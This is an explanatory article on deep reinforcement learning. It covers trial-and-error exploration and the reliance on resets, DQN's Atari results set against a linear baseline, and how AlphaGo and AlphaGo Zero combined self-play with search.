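# Deep reinforcement learning's landmark successes and the assumption of unconstrained trial and error

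## Trial-and-error learning and the claim that it was left unconstrained

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts a neural network so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Its famous results from 2013 onward include programs that played Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, a program that beat top professionals at the board game Go, and controllers that made robots walk and grasp.

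In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) listed Atari, robot locomotion and manipulation, and Go among the successes of deep reinforcement learning. They wrote that recent work of this kind assumed agents were "free to explore any behavior during learning", so long as performance improved. They thought this freedom might be unacceptable in many realistic settings. For example, a factory robot arm learning to assemble a product could damage itself, the plant or the people nearby.

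Whether the observation fits the systems on the list depends on how each of them learned, and that takes some vocabulary.

### The learning loop

Researchers call the learner the "agent" and everything it acts on the "environment." At each step, the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a reward, which is a single number. OpenAI's introductory guide, *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, distinguishes the state, which is a complete description of the world at that moment, from the observation, which may leave parts of it out. An observation can be a grid of pixel values or a robot's joint angles and velocities. Actions may come from a finite set, as in Atari and Go, or be continuous quantities, as in robot control.

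A reinforcement learning agent has only the reward to learn from. It isn't told which action would have been correct, whereas a supervised learning program trains on examples that include the right answer. The reward may also come late. In a board game, for example, an opening move can decide a win two hundred moves later.

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. It may always give the same action for the same observation, or it may give probabilities from which the agent draws. Training consists of changing the policy so that it earns more over the long run, and the measure of "more" is the return, the sum of rewards over time. Much of the theory uses a discounted version:

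R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. OpenAI's reasons for discounting are that people generally prefer cash now to cash later and that an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not have a finite value.

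Both the policy and the world can involve chance, so the same policy can produce different returns on different attempts. The agent's task is therefore to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[R], where E is the average over all possible attempts.

Most algorithms also use values. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The value of an action is the expected return from taking it once and following the policy after that. Values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the value of the place where the agent stands equals the reward it gets there plus the discounted value of wherever it lands next. An agent can use this rule to learn from every single step, without waiting for the game to end. Plaat, in *Learning to Play*, a textbook with a preface of April 2020, gives the standard update:

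V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate for state s and an estimate based on one step of experience, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the other. Suppose the agent values its present state at 5, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a state it values at 6. With γ = 0.9, the estimate from this step is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The difference is 1.4, so with α = 0.1 the old estimate rises from 5 to 5.14. Training repeats this correction a very large number of times.

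### What a neural network adds

In a small problem the agent can keep its estimates in a table, with one entry per state, but the table soon becomes too large. A picture of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and an agent will see only a tiny fraction of them. A neural network replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers, called parameters, than there are possible states. Since the same parameters serve every observation, what the agent learns from one screen also applies to similar screens. This made it practical to feed raw pixels to an agent without an engineer first deciding which features of the picture mattered. However, the output for an unfamiliar observation is an extrapolation. Plaat writes that training lets the program assign an unseen state to "some (hopefully appropriate) value or class", and the caveat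 in brackets is a serious one when the unseen state is dangerous.

In value-based methods, the network estimates how good each action is, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. In policy-based methods, the network outputs the action itself, or probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) adds a mixed family, actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and a value estimate together.

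The choice matters most for robots. Plaat explains that value-based methods work well when the agent has a finite set of actions, but less well when it must choose a distance or an arm movement from a continuous range. Policy-based methods handle continuous actions directly but tend to need many samples, because a reward that arrives long after an action is an unreliable guide to whether the action was good. The critic in an actor-critic method supplies a steadier signal. Reinforcement learning is broader than any one of these methods. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which works from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, counts any agent that learns through interaction to achieve a goal as a reinforcement learner, whether or not it uses a value function.

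### Episodes, resets and simulators

Training is usually divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task, such as a complete game or a fixed number of steps by a robot. A reset then restores a starting situation so that the agent can try again. Resetting a video game takes almost no effort, but on a robot, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) notes, it means running a hard-coded routine or having a person put things back by hand.

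Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, examined how heavily the standard set-up relies on resetting the environment between trials. In one of their examples, a robot learning to close a door needs somebody to open it again after each trial. Typical algorithms carry out thousands or millions of trials, they write, and typical set-ups provide a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds or minutes of operation. At that rate, a million steps of practice require 1,000 to 10,000 resets. When the researchers made resets rare in a set of simulated tasks, standard algorithms struggled and often got stuck, and so did earlier algorithms designed to work without resets. Some situations cannot be reversed by any sequence of actions, such as when a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach.

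A simulator removes most of this labour. It is a program that stands in for the world during training, computing the result of each action, returning the next observation and reward, and restoring the starting situation on command. A simulated robot can fall over without breaking anything. For a board game or a video game, the computer version is the task itself, so whatever the agent learns there applies in full. But a simulated robot only approximates a real one, and a policy trained on it may still fail on hardware.

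### Why the agent has to explore

Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. Suppose a walker goes to the next village every day by the only path she knows, which takes ten minutes. A second path leaves from the same gate, but she has never followed it. It may be a six-minute shortcut, or it may end at a cliff. If she receives a reward of −1 for each minute of walking, without discounting, the known path earns a return of −10.

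If she always takes the path with the best record, she will walk ten minutes every day for the rest of her life, because she learns nothing about the second path by walking the first. Plaat illustrates the same dilemma with a newcomer looking for the supermarket, for whom a bad guess wastes some time and effort but is less dangerous than one near the cliff.

A simple and very common remedy is the ε-greedy rule. The agent takes the best-looking action except for a small fraction of the time, ε (epsilon), when it picks another action at random. With ε = 0.1, the walker would take the second path on about ten of 100 walks. If that path is a shortcut, she will see a return of −6 on her first trip and can switch to it for good.

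Now suppose the path ends at the cliff, the designer has set the reward for a fall at −100, and a reset puts her back at the gate. She learns from the first fall that the path is bad, but she still takes it on one walk in ten while ε stays at 0.1, because the random choice doesn't depend on what she has learned. Her average return is then 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100), or −19 per walk. Designers can shrink ε as training goes on, which makes falls rarer, but by then she will have fallen many times.

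Mathematical guarantees also favor unconstrained exploration. Proofs that an algorithm will arrive at the best policy usually assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Taken literally, this would require the walker to keep returning to the cliff forever. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* extends the assumption to continuous problems, but its conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so an agent may learn well without meeting them.

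Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, with probability 1, an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated" if its behaviour is guaranteed to approach the best possible in any environment that follows computable probabilities. "Incapacitated" means that the agent loses all ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward for ever, so the agent keeps trying everything. Practical agents that explore by the ε-greedy rule have no guarantee this broad, so the theorem does not apply to them. But it suggests that the conflict between thorough exploration and survival is not just a flaw in one exploration rule.

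Much of the field avoids the conflict by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by acting suitably, and so can recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before they could be reasonably explored. A reset can be seen as providing ergodicity from outside, since it puts even a fallen walker back at its starting position.

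### No term for "never"

Nothing in the basic objective forbids the cliff. The walker maximises expected return, and a fall enters the calculation only through the reward attached to it. Suppose she has learned that the second path does reach the village in six minutes, but that its edge gives way with probability q. She does better on it whenever

(1 − q) × (−6) + q × (−100) > −10,

which works out to q < 4/94, or about 4.3%. A walker who has learned her lesson perfectly will therefore accept as much as one fall in 24 walks to save four minutes on the others. Raise the penalty to −1,000 and the threshold drops to about 0.4%, or one fall in 250 walks. A larger finite penalty moves the threshold closer to zero without ever reaching it. If the designer forgets the penalty altogether, and a fall merely ends the episode after two minutes, the return from falling is −2 and the cliff becomes the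 best route on the map.

The averaging causes a further difficulty. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that an expected value is a mean over infinitely many runs and may not capture what a single agent experiences over one long run. A walker who can start again after each fall collects something close to the average, but without resets her first fall ends the run.

The standard notation also leaves out constraints. *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista's (2026) textbook on modern deep methods, begins with symbols for state, action, reward, policy, value and discount, and introduces costs and constraints only in later chapters. A designer who wants a limit that extra reward cannot outweigh has to add it separately, as a cost with its own upper limit, which is how constrained methods such as Achiam and colleagues' work.

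For any system on the 2017 list, a reader should first ask what input it took, since a policy can respond only to what it observes. The reader should then ask where the system trained, and whether a reset there took a line of code or an afternoon of a technician's work. The amount of experience also matters, because an agent that needs millions of trials will make most of its mistakes during them. Finally, the reader should ask who or what those mistakes affected, whether a score in a computer's memory, a robot's gearbox, or a person within reach of its arm.

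## Atari: learning to play from screen pixels

In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, trained neural networks to play Atari 2600 video games from the picture on the screen. They called the program a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its main techniques were about twenty years old, but most researchers had given up on combining them after one early success that nobody could repeat.

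### Backgammon and camera images

Gerald Tesauro built the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. A network with a single hidden layer estimated how good each position was, and the program improved these estimates by playing against itself. Tesauro reported in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* that it started from random weights and reached a strong intermediate level with only a plain description of the board as input. It came close to the world's best players after he also gave the network hand-crafted features.

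Researchers then tried the method on chess, Go and checkers, with less success. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the first DQN paper, describes a widespread belief that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because of its dice. The rolls lead to positions that neither player would have chosen, so the program explores a good deal without making random moves. They may also make the value change more smoothly from one position to the next, which makes it easier for a network to learn.

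In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair (1996) trained a 4,000-parameter network to play backgammon without reinforcement learning. They used simple hill-climbing, changing the weights at random and keeping changes that won games. The network became a competitive player, and they concluded that TD-Gammon's success owed less to Tesauro's learning rule than to having a program improve by playing against itself. However, their player was much weaker than TD-Gammon, so the experiment doesn't show what made TD-Gammon so strong.

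Researchers had also shown that Q-learning, the method DQN is named after, could diverge when a neural network supplied the estimates, meaning that the estimates could move away from the true values instead of settling. Most work therefore moved to linear formulas, which had better convergence guarantees. Plaat recalls that people who wrote game programs widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that many master's theses had confirmed this.

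The earlier method most similar to DQN was neural fitted Q-iteration, which Martin Riedmiller published in 2005. It trained a network towards the same kind of target as DQN, but each update went through the whole store of past experience, so updates took more computation as the store grew. In 2010 Sascha Lange and Riedmiller extended the approach to camera images. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the picture, and then applied reinforcement learning to those numbers. According to Mnih and colleagues, whose team included Riedmiller, this worked on simple real-world control tasks.

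An autoencoder that compresses the screen images first takes no account of reward. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, so the autoencoder can lose it with hardly any effect on the quality of the rebuilt picture. DQN had no separate compression stage and used the same training signal for every layer, from the pixels to the choice of action.

### From the screen to an action

The games ran in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a learning program play Atari 2600 games on an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. It became a standard test partly because the games are varied and interesting to people, and because independent designers made them, so an experimenter cannot shape the task to suit a method (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020, *Agent57*).

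The emulator produces 60 colour frames a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. DQN's software converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covered the playing area. It then stacked the last four frames, which gave the network 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers as input. The stack shows movement, whereas a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

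The network's first layers were convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, and each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it appears. The 2013 network had 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, followed by 32 filters of 4 by 4 that worked on the output of the first 16. A layer of 256 units then combined information from the whole screen. These sizes imply roughly 680,000 adjustable weights.

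The last layer had one output for each action the game allowed, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each output estimated Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. One pass through the network produced all the estimates, and the program took the action with the highest one, except when the exploration rule called for a random action.

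### One correction, step by step

After each move, the software could compare the network's estimate with a target built from what happened next:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The reward r and the discount γ are as before, and max Q(s′, a′) is the network's highest estimate for the next situation, s′. Suppose the program moves the paddle left in Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, and receives a reward of 1. If the discount is 0.99 and the highest estimate for the next situation is 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had valued the move at 5.2, its estimate was 0.75 too low. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the square of this gap. If the game had ended on that move, the target would be 1, because there would be no future rewards to add.

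DQN calculates its target as if it will take the best next action, even if it then picks a random one. It can therefore learn about good play while making many bad moves. But its estimates leave out the damage its random moves will do. It can rate a position one wrong move from disaster as highly as a safe one, even while it picks about a tenth of its moves at random.

Mnih and colleagues stored the most recent million moves in a replay memory and, at each step, trained the network on 32 of them drawn at random. Successive screens of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order adjusts itself to whatever is happening at that moment. If moving left looks best, for example, most of the new data will come from the left of the screen. Drawing at random from a long stretch of play evens out the training data.

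Replay also lets the program learn more from each move. The program draws 32 moves per step from a memory of a million, so each stored move comes up about 32 times on average before a new one overwrites it. A program that has lost a life once can learn from that loss repeatedly without losing another. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's summary of its later paper in *Nature*, reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

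The *Nature* version also added a target network. In the example above, the same network produced both the estimate of 5.2 and the best next value of 5 used in the target. A correction that raises the estimate tends to raise the next value too, because neighbouring screens look alike. If the next value rises to 5.1, the target moves from 5.95 to 6.05, so the network's own corrections keep moving theference point it is trained towards. DeepMind therefore computed targets with a frozen copy of the network and refreshed the copy only at intervals, which kept the target at 5.95 between refreshes.

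### What "raw pixels" left out

Mnih and colleagues correctly wrote that their network learned only from the screen images, the reward, an end-of-game signal and the list of available actions. But the reward and the end-of-game signal helped a great deal. The emulator provided every change in the score as a number and signaled when the game was over. A robot arm with a camera has neither signal unless an engineer builds something to detect success and failure.

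Besides cropping the screen and converting it to grey scale, the researchers had the program choose an action only on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, which let it play about four times as many games with the same amount of computation. In Space Invaders they used every third frame, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth. They also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that one learning rate would suit all the games, but this meant the network could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

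The *Nature* experiments used more knowledge of each game. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, point out that DeepMind restricted the program to the joystick moves that have a distinct effect in each game and, during training, ended the episode whenever the player lost a life. If the Breakout move above had also lost a life, its target would have been 1 instead of 5.95. Liang and colleagues suspect that ending episodes this way encourages policies that avoid dying, though they did not test it. The program still had to lose lives to learn which moves lose them.

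### The scores in 2013 and 2015

The 2013 paper used the same network design and settings for all seven games, apart from the change for Space Invaders. The human figures are an expert player's median scores after about two hours on each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
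| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN's average score beat those of the earlier learning methods on all seven games. Mnih and colleagues claimed the best result on only six because they also compared DQN with an evolutionary method that relied on a hand-built object detector. That method's best game of Space Invaders scored 1,720, against 1,075 for DQN's best. DQN scored higher than the human expert on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. It scored far lower on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to these games requiring strategies that extend over long periods.

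For the *Nature* paper, DeepMind trained DQN on 49 games for 200 million frames each, or about 38 days of continuous play per game at 60 frames a second. Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of the 49. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out.

To compare games with different scoring, the team used a scale on which random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%:

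100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

DQN's normalized score on Breakout is 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,330%. On Private Eye, a detective game in which the tester scored 69,571 and DQN 1,788, it is about 2.5%. DQN reached at least 75% on 29 of the 49 games. The phrase "human-level control" in the paper's title therefore describes a little over half of the games, by a standard somewhat below the tester's level.

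### Montezuma's Revenge

DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, the same as random play, while the human tester scored 4,367. The player explores a maze of ladders, ropes and traps. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues place the game among those where hundreds of actions may pass before the first positive reward.

Until that reward arrives, the corrections contain no information about what to do. Every target is 0 plus the discounted value of the next screen, and nothing in the program's experience shows that one screen is more worth reaching than another. The ε-greedy rule then has to produce the right sequence of actions by luck. If the first reward took 20 particular choices in a row, with 18 actions available each time, random play would find it about once in 10²⁵ attempts. The real game is easier because many routes lead to the same place, but a long sequence of useful moves is still improbable.

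Bad luck in exploration cannot fully explain DQN's result on Montezuma's Revenge. Liang and colleagues trained a much simpler program on the same number of frames as DQN, also with ε-greedy exploration, and it averaged 778 points over 24 training runs, with a best run of 2,508. They offer two guesses about why DQN did worse. Rare rewards may give a deep network too weak a signal to learn both what to look for and how to play, or random draws from the replay memory may seldom include the few moves that mattered.

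### How much the deep network contributed

Liang and colleagues built that simpler program to find out whether DQN's success came from features the network discovered in each game or from general assumptions built into its design. They wrote one list of yes-or-no features for all the games and used reinforcement learning to set a weight for each feature. The program calculated the value of an action as the weighted sum of these features.

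They began with features such as "there is a red pixel in this region" and added relations between pairs, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. Like a convolutional filter, these pair features detect the same pattern anywhere on the screen. To capture motion, they added features that compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier. They also grouped touching pixels of one colour into blobs, a crude way of finding objects. The full set had about 115 million possible features, of which only a small fraction ever occurred.

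The median of the 24 runs beat DQN's published score on 21 of the 49 games, and the best run beat it on 32. The median run met DeepMind's 75% standard on 20 games and the best run on 34, compared with 29 for DQN. On ordinary processors, the linear method made 56 to 300 decisions a second, while DQN made about five. Liang and colleagues judged their method competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

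DeepMind had reported only one training run per game, which prevented a more definite comparison. It had also tested the network every four million frames and kept the best version, which can hide a collapse later in training. Relative performance varied greatly between games. DQN scored 57,997 on Star Gunner, compared with the linear program's average of 1,228, but only 328 on Frostbite, compared with the linear program's 3,390.

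This weakens the claim that playing Atari at this level required deep learning. It is a weaker criticism of DQN as a method, because Liang and colleagues designed their features after studying what DQN's network could represent, and coloured blobs would describe a photograph poorly. Both programs needed 200 million frames of trial and error per game, so using a weighted sum instead of a deep network did not change the amount of training required.

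### Counting the random moves

In the 2013 experiments, ε started at 1, so every action was random. The researchers lowered it linearly to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there for the remaining nine million. It averaged 0.55 over the first million, so if each counted frame is one decision, the agent made 550,000 random choices in that period and 900,000 (0.1 × 9,000,000) in the rest of training. The total is 1.45 million random choices per game, or about one decision in seven.

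Because of frame skipping, the number of random decisions depends on whether Mnih and colleagues count decisions or screens as frames, which they do not say. If a frame is a screen and each decision covers four, the program made 2.5 million decisions, about 362,500 of them random. Those random decisions controlled the game for 1.45 million screens, or nearly seven hours of play. If a frame is a decision, the program made 1.45 million random decisions, which covered 5.8 million screens, or about 27 hours.

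A random choice sometimes matches the action that the network rates highest, one time in four when the game has four actions and one time in 18 when it has 18. If the program made one decision per frame, between 1.09 and 1.37 million moves therefore went against the network's best estimate. That estimate was poor early in training, so the program also made many mistakes that this count leaves out.

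The later runs were longer, at 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions at four frames per decision. If the team kept the 2013 schedule and counted it in decisions, about 5.45 million decisions in each game were random, or about 267 million across all 49 games.

A mistake by the program led, at worst, to a lost life in an emulator. If it crashed its car in Enduro or lost its submarine in Seaquest, the software would start another game. Nothing needed repair, and only computing time was lost. DeepMind had no reason to limit what the program tried, and the interface had no separate signal for harm that DeepMind could have used to set a limit.

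Free resets could even distort what a method learned. Mnih and colleagues note that the evolutionary programs, which used the emulator's reset to train repeatedly on identical sequences, found and exploited design flaws in several games. They kept 5% of DQN's actions random during testing to make it less dependent on an exact sequence of events.

### After DQN

Later programs improved on DQN but still did not pass the human benchmark on every game. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, MuZero passed it on 51 of 57 games and R2D2 on 52. MuZero plans ahead with a learned model of the game, while R2D2 is a descendant of DQN whose network carries information forward from earlier frames. On the remaining games, these programs often failed to learn. One such game was Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so a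 mistake near the top is not penalized until much later.

In March 2020 their own program, Agent57, became the first to pass the benchmark on all 57. It added a reward for novelty to the reward from the game:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward is high when a screen differs from those earlier in the same episode, and higher still when it also differs from those seen in training as a whole. Agent57 learned 32 policies at once, with different values of β and of the discount. Policies with a large β explored, while those with a β near zero tried to score points. Discounts ranged from 0.99, at which rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly count, to 0.9999, at which rewards tens of thousands of steps away still matter. A selection rule gave more playing time to whichever policies had recently scored well.

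Agent57 handled the hardest games by exploring more, with a bonus for reaching situations it had not met before. This works well in a game, where the worst outcome is a lost life. The same bonus would reward a walking robot the first time it fell down a flight of stairs, even though the fall could damage it.

Agent57 also trained for 90 billion frames per game, about 47 years of play at 60 frames a second, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). Its average score on Asterix was 2,778 after one billion frames, well below the human tester's 8,503, and reached 763,477 by 90 billion. The paper's successor agent, MEME, averaged 861,781 on the same game after 200 million frames. The saving varied by game. On Alien, MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, while Agent57 finished with 252,890.

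Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced DreamerV3 in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2025. The algorithm learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. Atari games, robot simulations and the building game Minecraft were among its test beds.

In 2025 and 2026, passing the human benchmark on Atari is no longer a new result. The benchmark may also be low, as Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge, because people may be able to beat the recorded human scores. The games remain useful for measuring how much practice a method needs. MEME still uses 200 million frames per game, or 38 days of play, while the human expert of 2013 had about two hours of practice.

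## Go: learning by self-play and search

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Plaat writes that experts had expected computers to need at least another ten years to reach grandmaster level. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became much stronger.

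### Why Go was hard for computers

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game. That makes about 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences of moves. The same estimate for chess, with 35 moves per turn and 80 turns, is about 10¹²³.

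Chess programs can't search to the end of the game either. They look some moves ahead and then score the resulting positions with a formula. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a formula written by hand. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. In Go, all the stones are alike, and whether a group survives can depend on a fight on the other side of the board. Many researchers believed that no workable scoring formula for Go existed.

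Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, needs no formula to judge a position. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the position to the end and counts how often each side wins. It then spends more of these playouts on the moves that have done well so far, and deliberately skips others. Plaat recalls that this upset researchers of his generation, who had learned to check every move because one that looks harmless can allow a strong reply. Yet the new method worked much better in Go than the older one. It brought programs to a strong amateur level, where they stayed for years.

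### From human games to self-play

DeepMind began with a policy network, a 13-layer convolutional network that takes in a position and gives a probability for every legal move. The team trained it by supervised learning on about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between highly ranked players on an online Go server, with the human player's move as the correct answer. On positions held back for testing, the network picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much cruder policy for quick playouts. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move, compared with the policy network's 3 milliseconds.

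The team then copied the policy network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. The reward was 0 until the game ended, when the winner received +1 and the loser −1. Training raised the probability of every move the network had made in games it won and lowered the probability of every move it had made in games it lost. A won game can include terrible moves, but good moves appear more often in wins, so the mistaken updates tend to average out. The network played 1.28 million games in one day on 50 graphics processors, in 10,000 batches of 128.

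The reward in Go comes only at the end, but one side wins every game, however badly both play, so each self-play game contains some information. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, DQN scored nothing and had no reward to learn from. The opponent in self-play also improves along with the learner, as it did for TD-Gammon. The team drew each opponent at random from a pool of older versions of the network, because a network that plays only its latest version may learn tricks that don't work against anyone else.

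After this training, the network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate human players. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

DeepMind also trained a value network to predict the winner from a single position. When first trained on complete human games, the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the result is easy to memorise. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and kept one position from each, which cut the error on new games to 0.234. To vary these positions further, the program played one random legal move in each game just before the kept position.

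### How the search combined the networks

During a match, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations, adding to it with each simulation. A simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is an exploration bonus, which favours moves with a high probability from the policy network and shrinks as more simulations go through them.

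When a simulation reached a position at the edge of the tree, the value network estimated its value, v, and a quick playout to the end of the game gave a result, z. AlphaGo combined them as (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ = 0.5 to weight them equally, and used the combined value to update Q and N for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it played the move it had tried most often.

Suppose move A has Q = 0.10, P = 0.6 and nine simulations, while move B has Q = 0.05, P = 0.3 and one simulation. If the constant in the bonus is 1, A's total is 0.10 + 0.6/10 = 0.16 and B's is 0.05 + 0.3/2 = 0.20, so the next simulation tries B. At the edge of the tree, the value network gives 0.3 but the playout ends in a loss, for a combined result of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. B's average falls to (0.05 − 0.35)/2 = −0.15 and its total to −0.15 + 0.3/3 = −0.05. The search then returns to A. (In the full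 formula, the constant also grows slowly with the number of simulations.)

The search used the policy network trained only to imitate human players, although the network further trained by self-play was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume that the imitation network worked better in the search because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning favors a single best move. Self-play therefore contributed to AlphaGo's match play through the value network, which had learned from the stronger policy network's games.

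No single part accounted for the program's strength. The team rated different versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The complete program on one machine scored 2,890. It scored 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the playouts, and 1,517 with only the policy network and no search. Crazy Stone, the best of the earlier programs, scored 1,929.

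### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in a formal match. It ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games they also played, which allowed less thinking time and, by prior agreement, did not count toward the match result.

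Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. The version of AlphaGo that beat him 4–1 in Seoul had larger networks, and its value network had learned from games that AlphaGo played using search. Lee won the fourth game after playing move 78, which the program's networks had rated as unlikely. In 2017 AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

### AlphaGo Zero: learning from search

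AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017), started from random play. It replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that outputs both move probabilities p and a value v. It also dropped the quick playouts, so the search evaluated positions using only the network's value.

The main change was in how the network learned. A search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, because it examines the positions that could follow. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move of every self-play game and recorded how often the search tried each move. These frequencies, π, became the target for the network's move probabilities, and the game's final result, z, became the target for its value estimate. A better network made the next search stronger, which then supplied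 better targets.

Training minimised the following loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third, scaled by c = 0.0001, penalises large weights θ to keep the network from memorising its data.

For example, suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the search tries them 960, 480 and 160 times. The target π is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second term equals −(0.6 log 0.2 + 0.3 log 0.5 + 0.1 log 0.3), or about 1.29, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched π. If the network's value for the position was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training therefore makes the first move more likely and raises the network's value for the position.

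To keep the games varied, the program chose its first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search had tried each one. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any legal move. Whereas DQN actually played the random moves chosen by its ε-greedy rule, the noise in AlphaGo Zero only leads the search to consider a move, and a move that loses in simulation gets few further tries. The program can make many of its mistakes inside the search, provided that its simulator predicts the consequences correctly.

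### Three days and forty days of training

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Size of network | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Opponent | The version that beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master |
| Result over 100 games | 100–0 | 89–11 |

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee. In the match between the two programs, AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised processors, while the older program used 48. After the longer training run, AlphaGo Zero played AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same algorithm but also human games and hand-made features. AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

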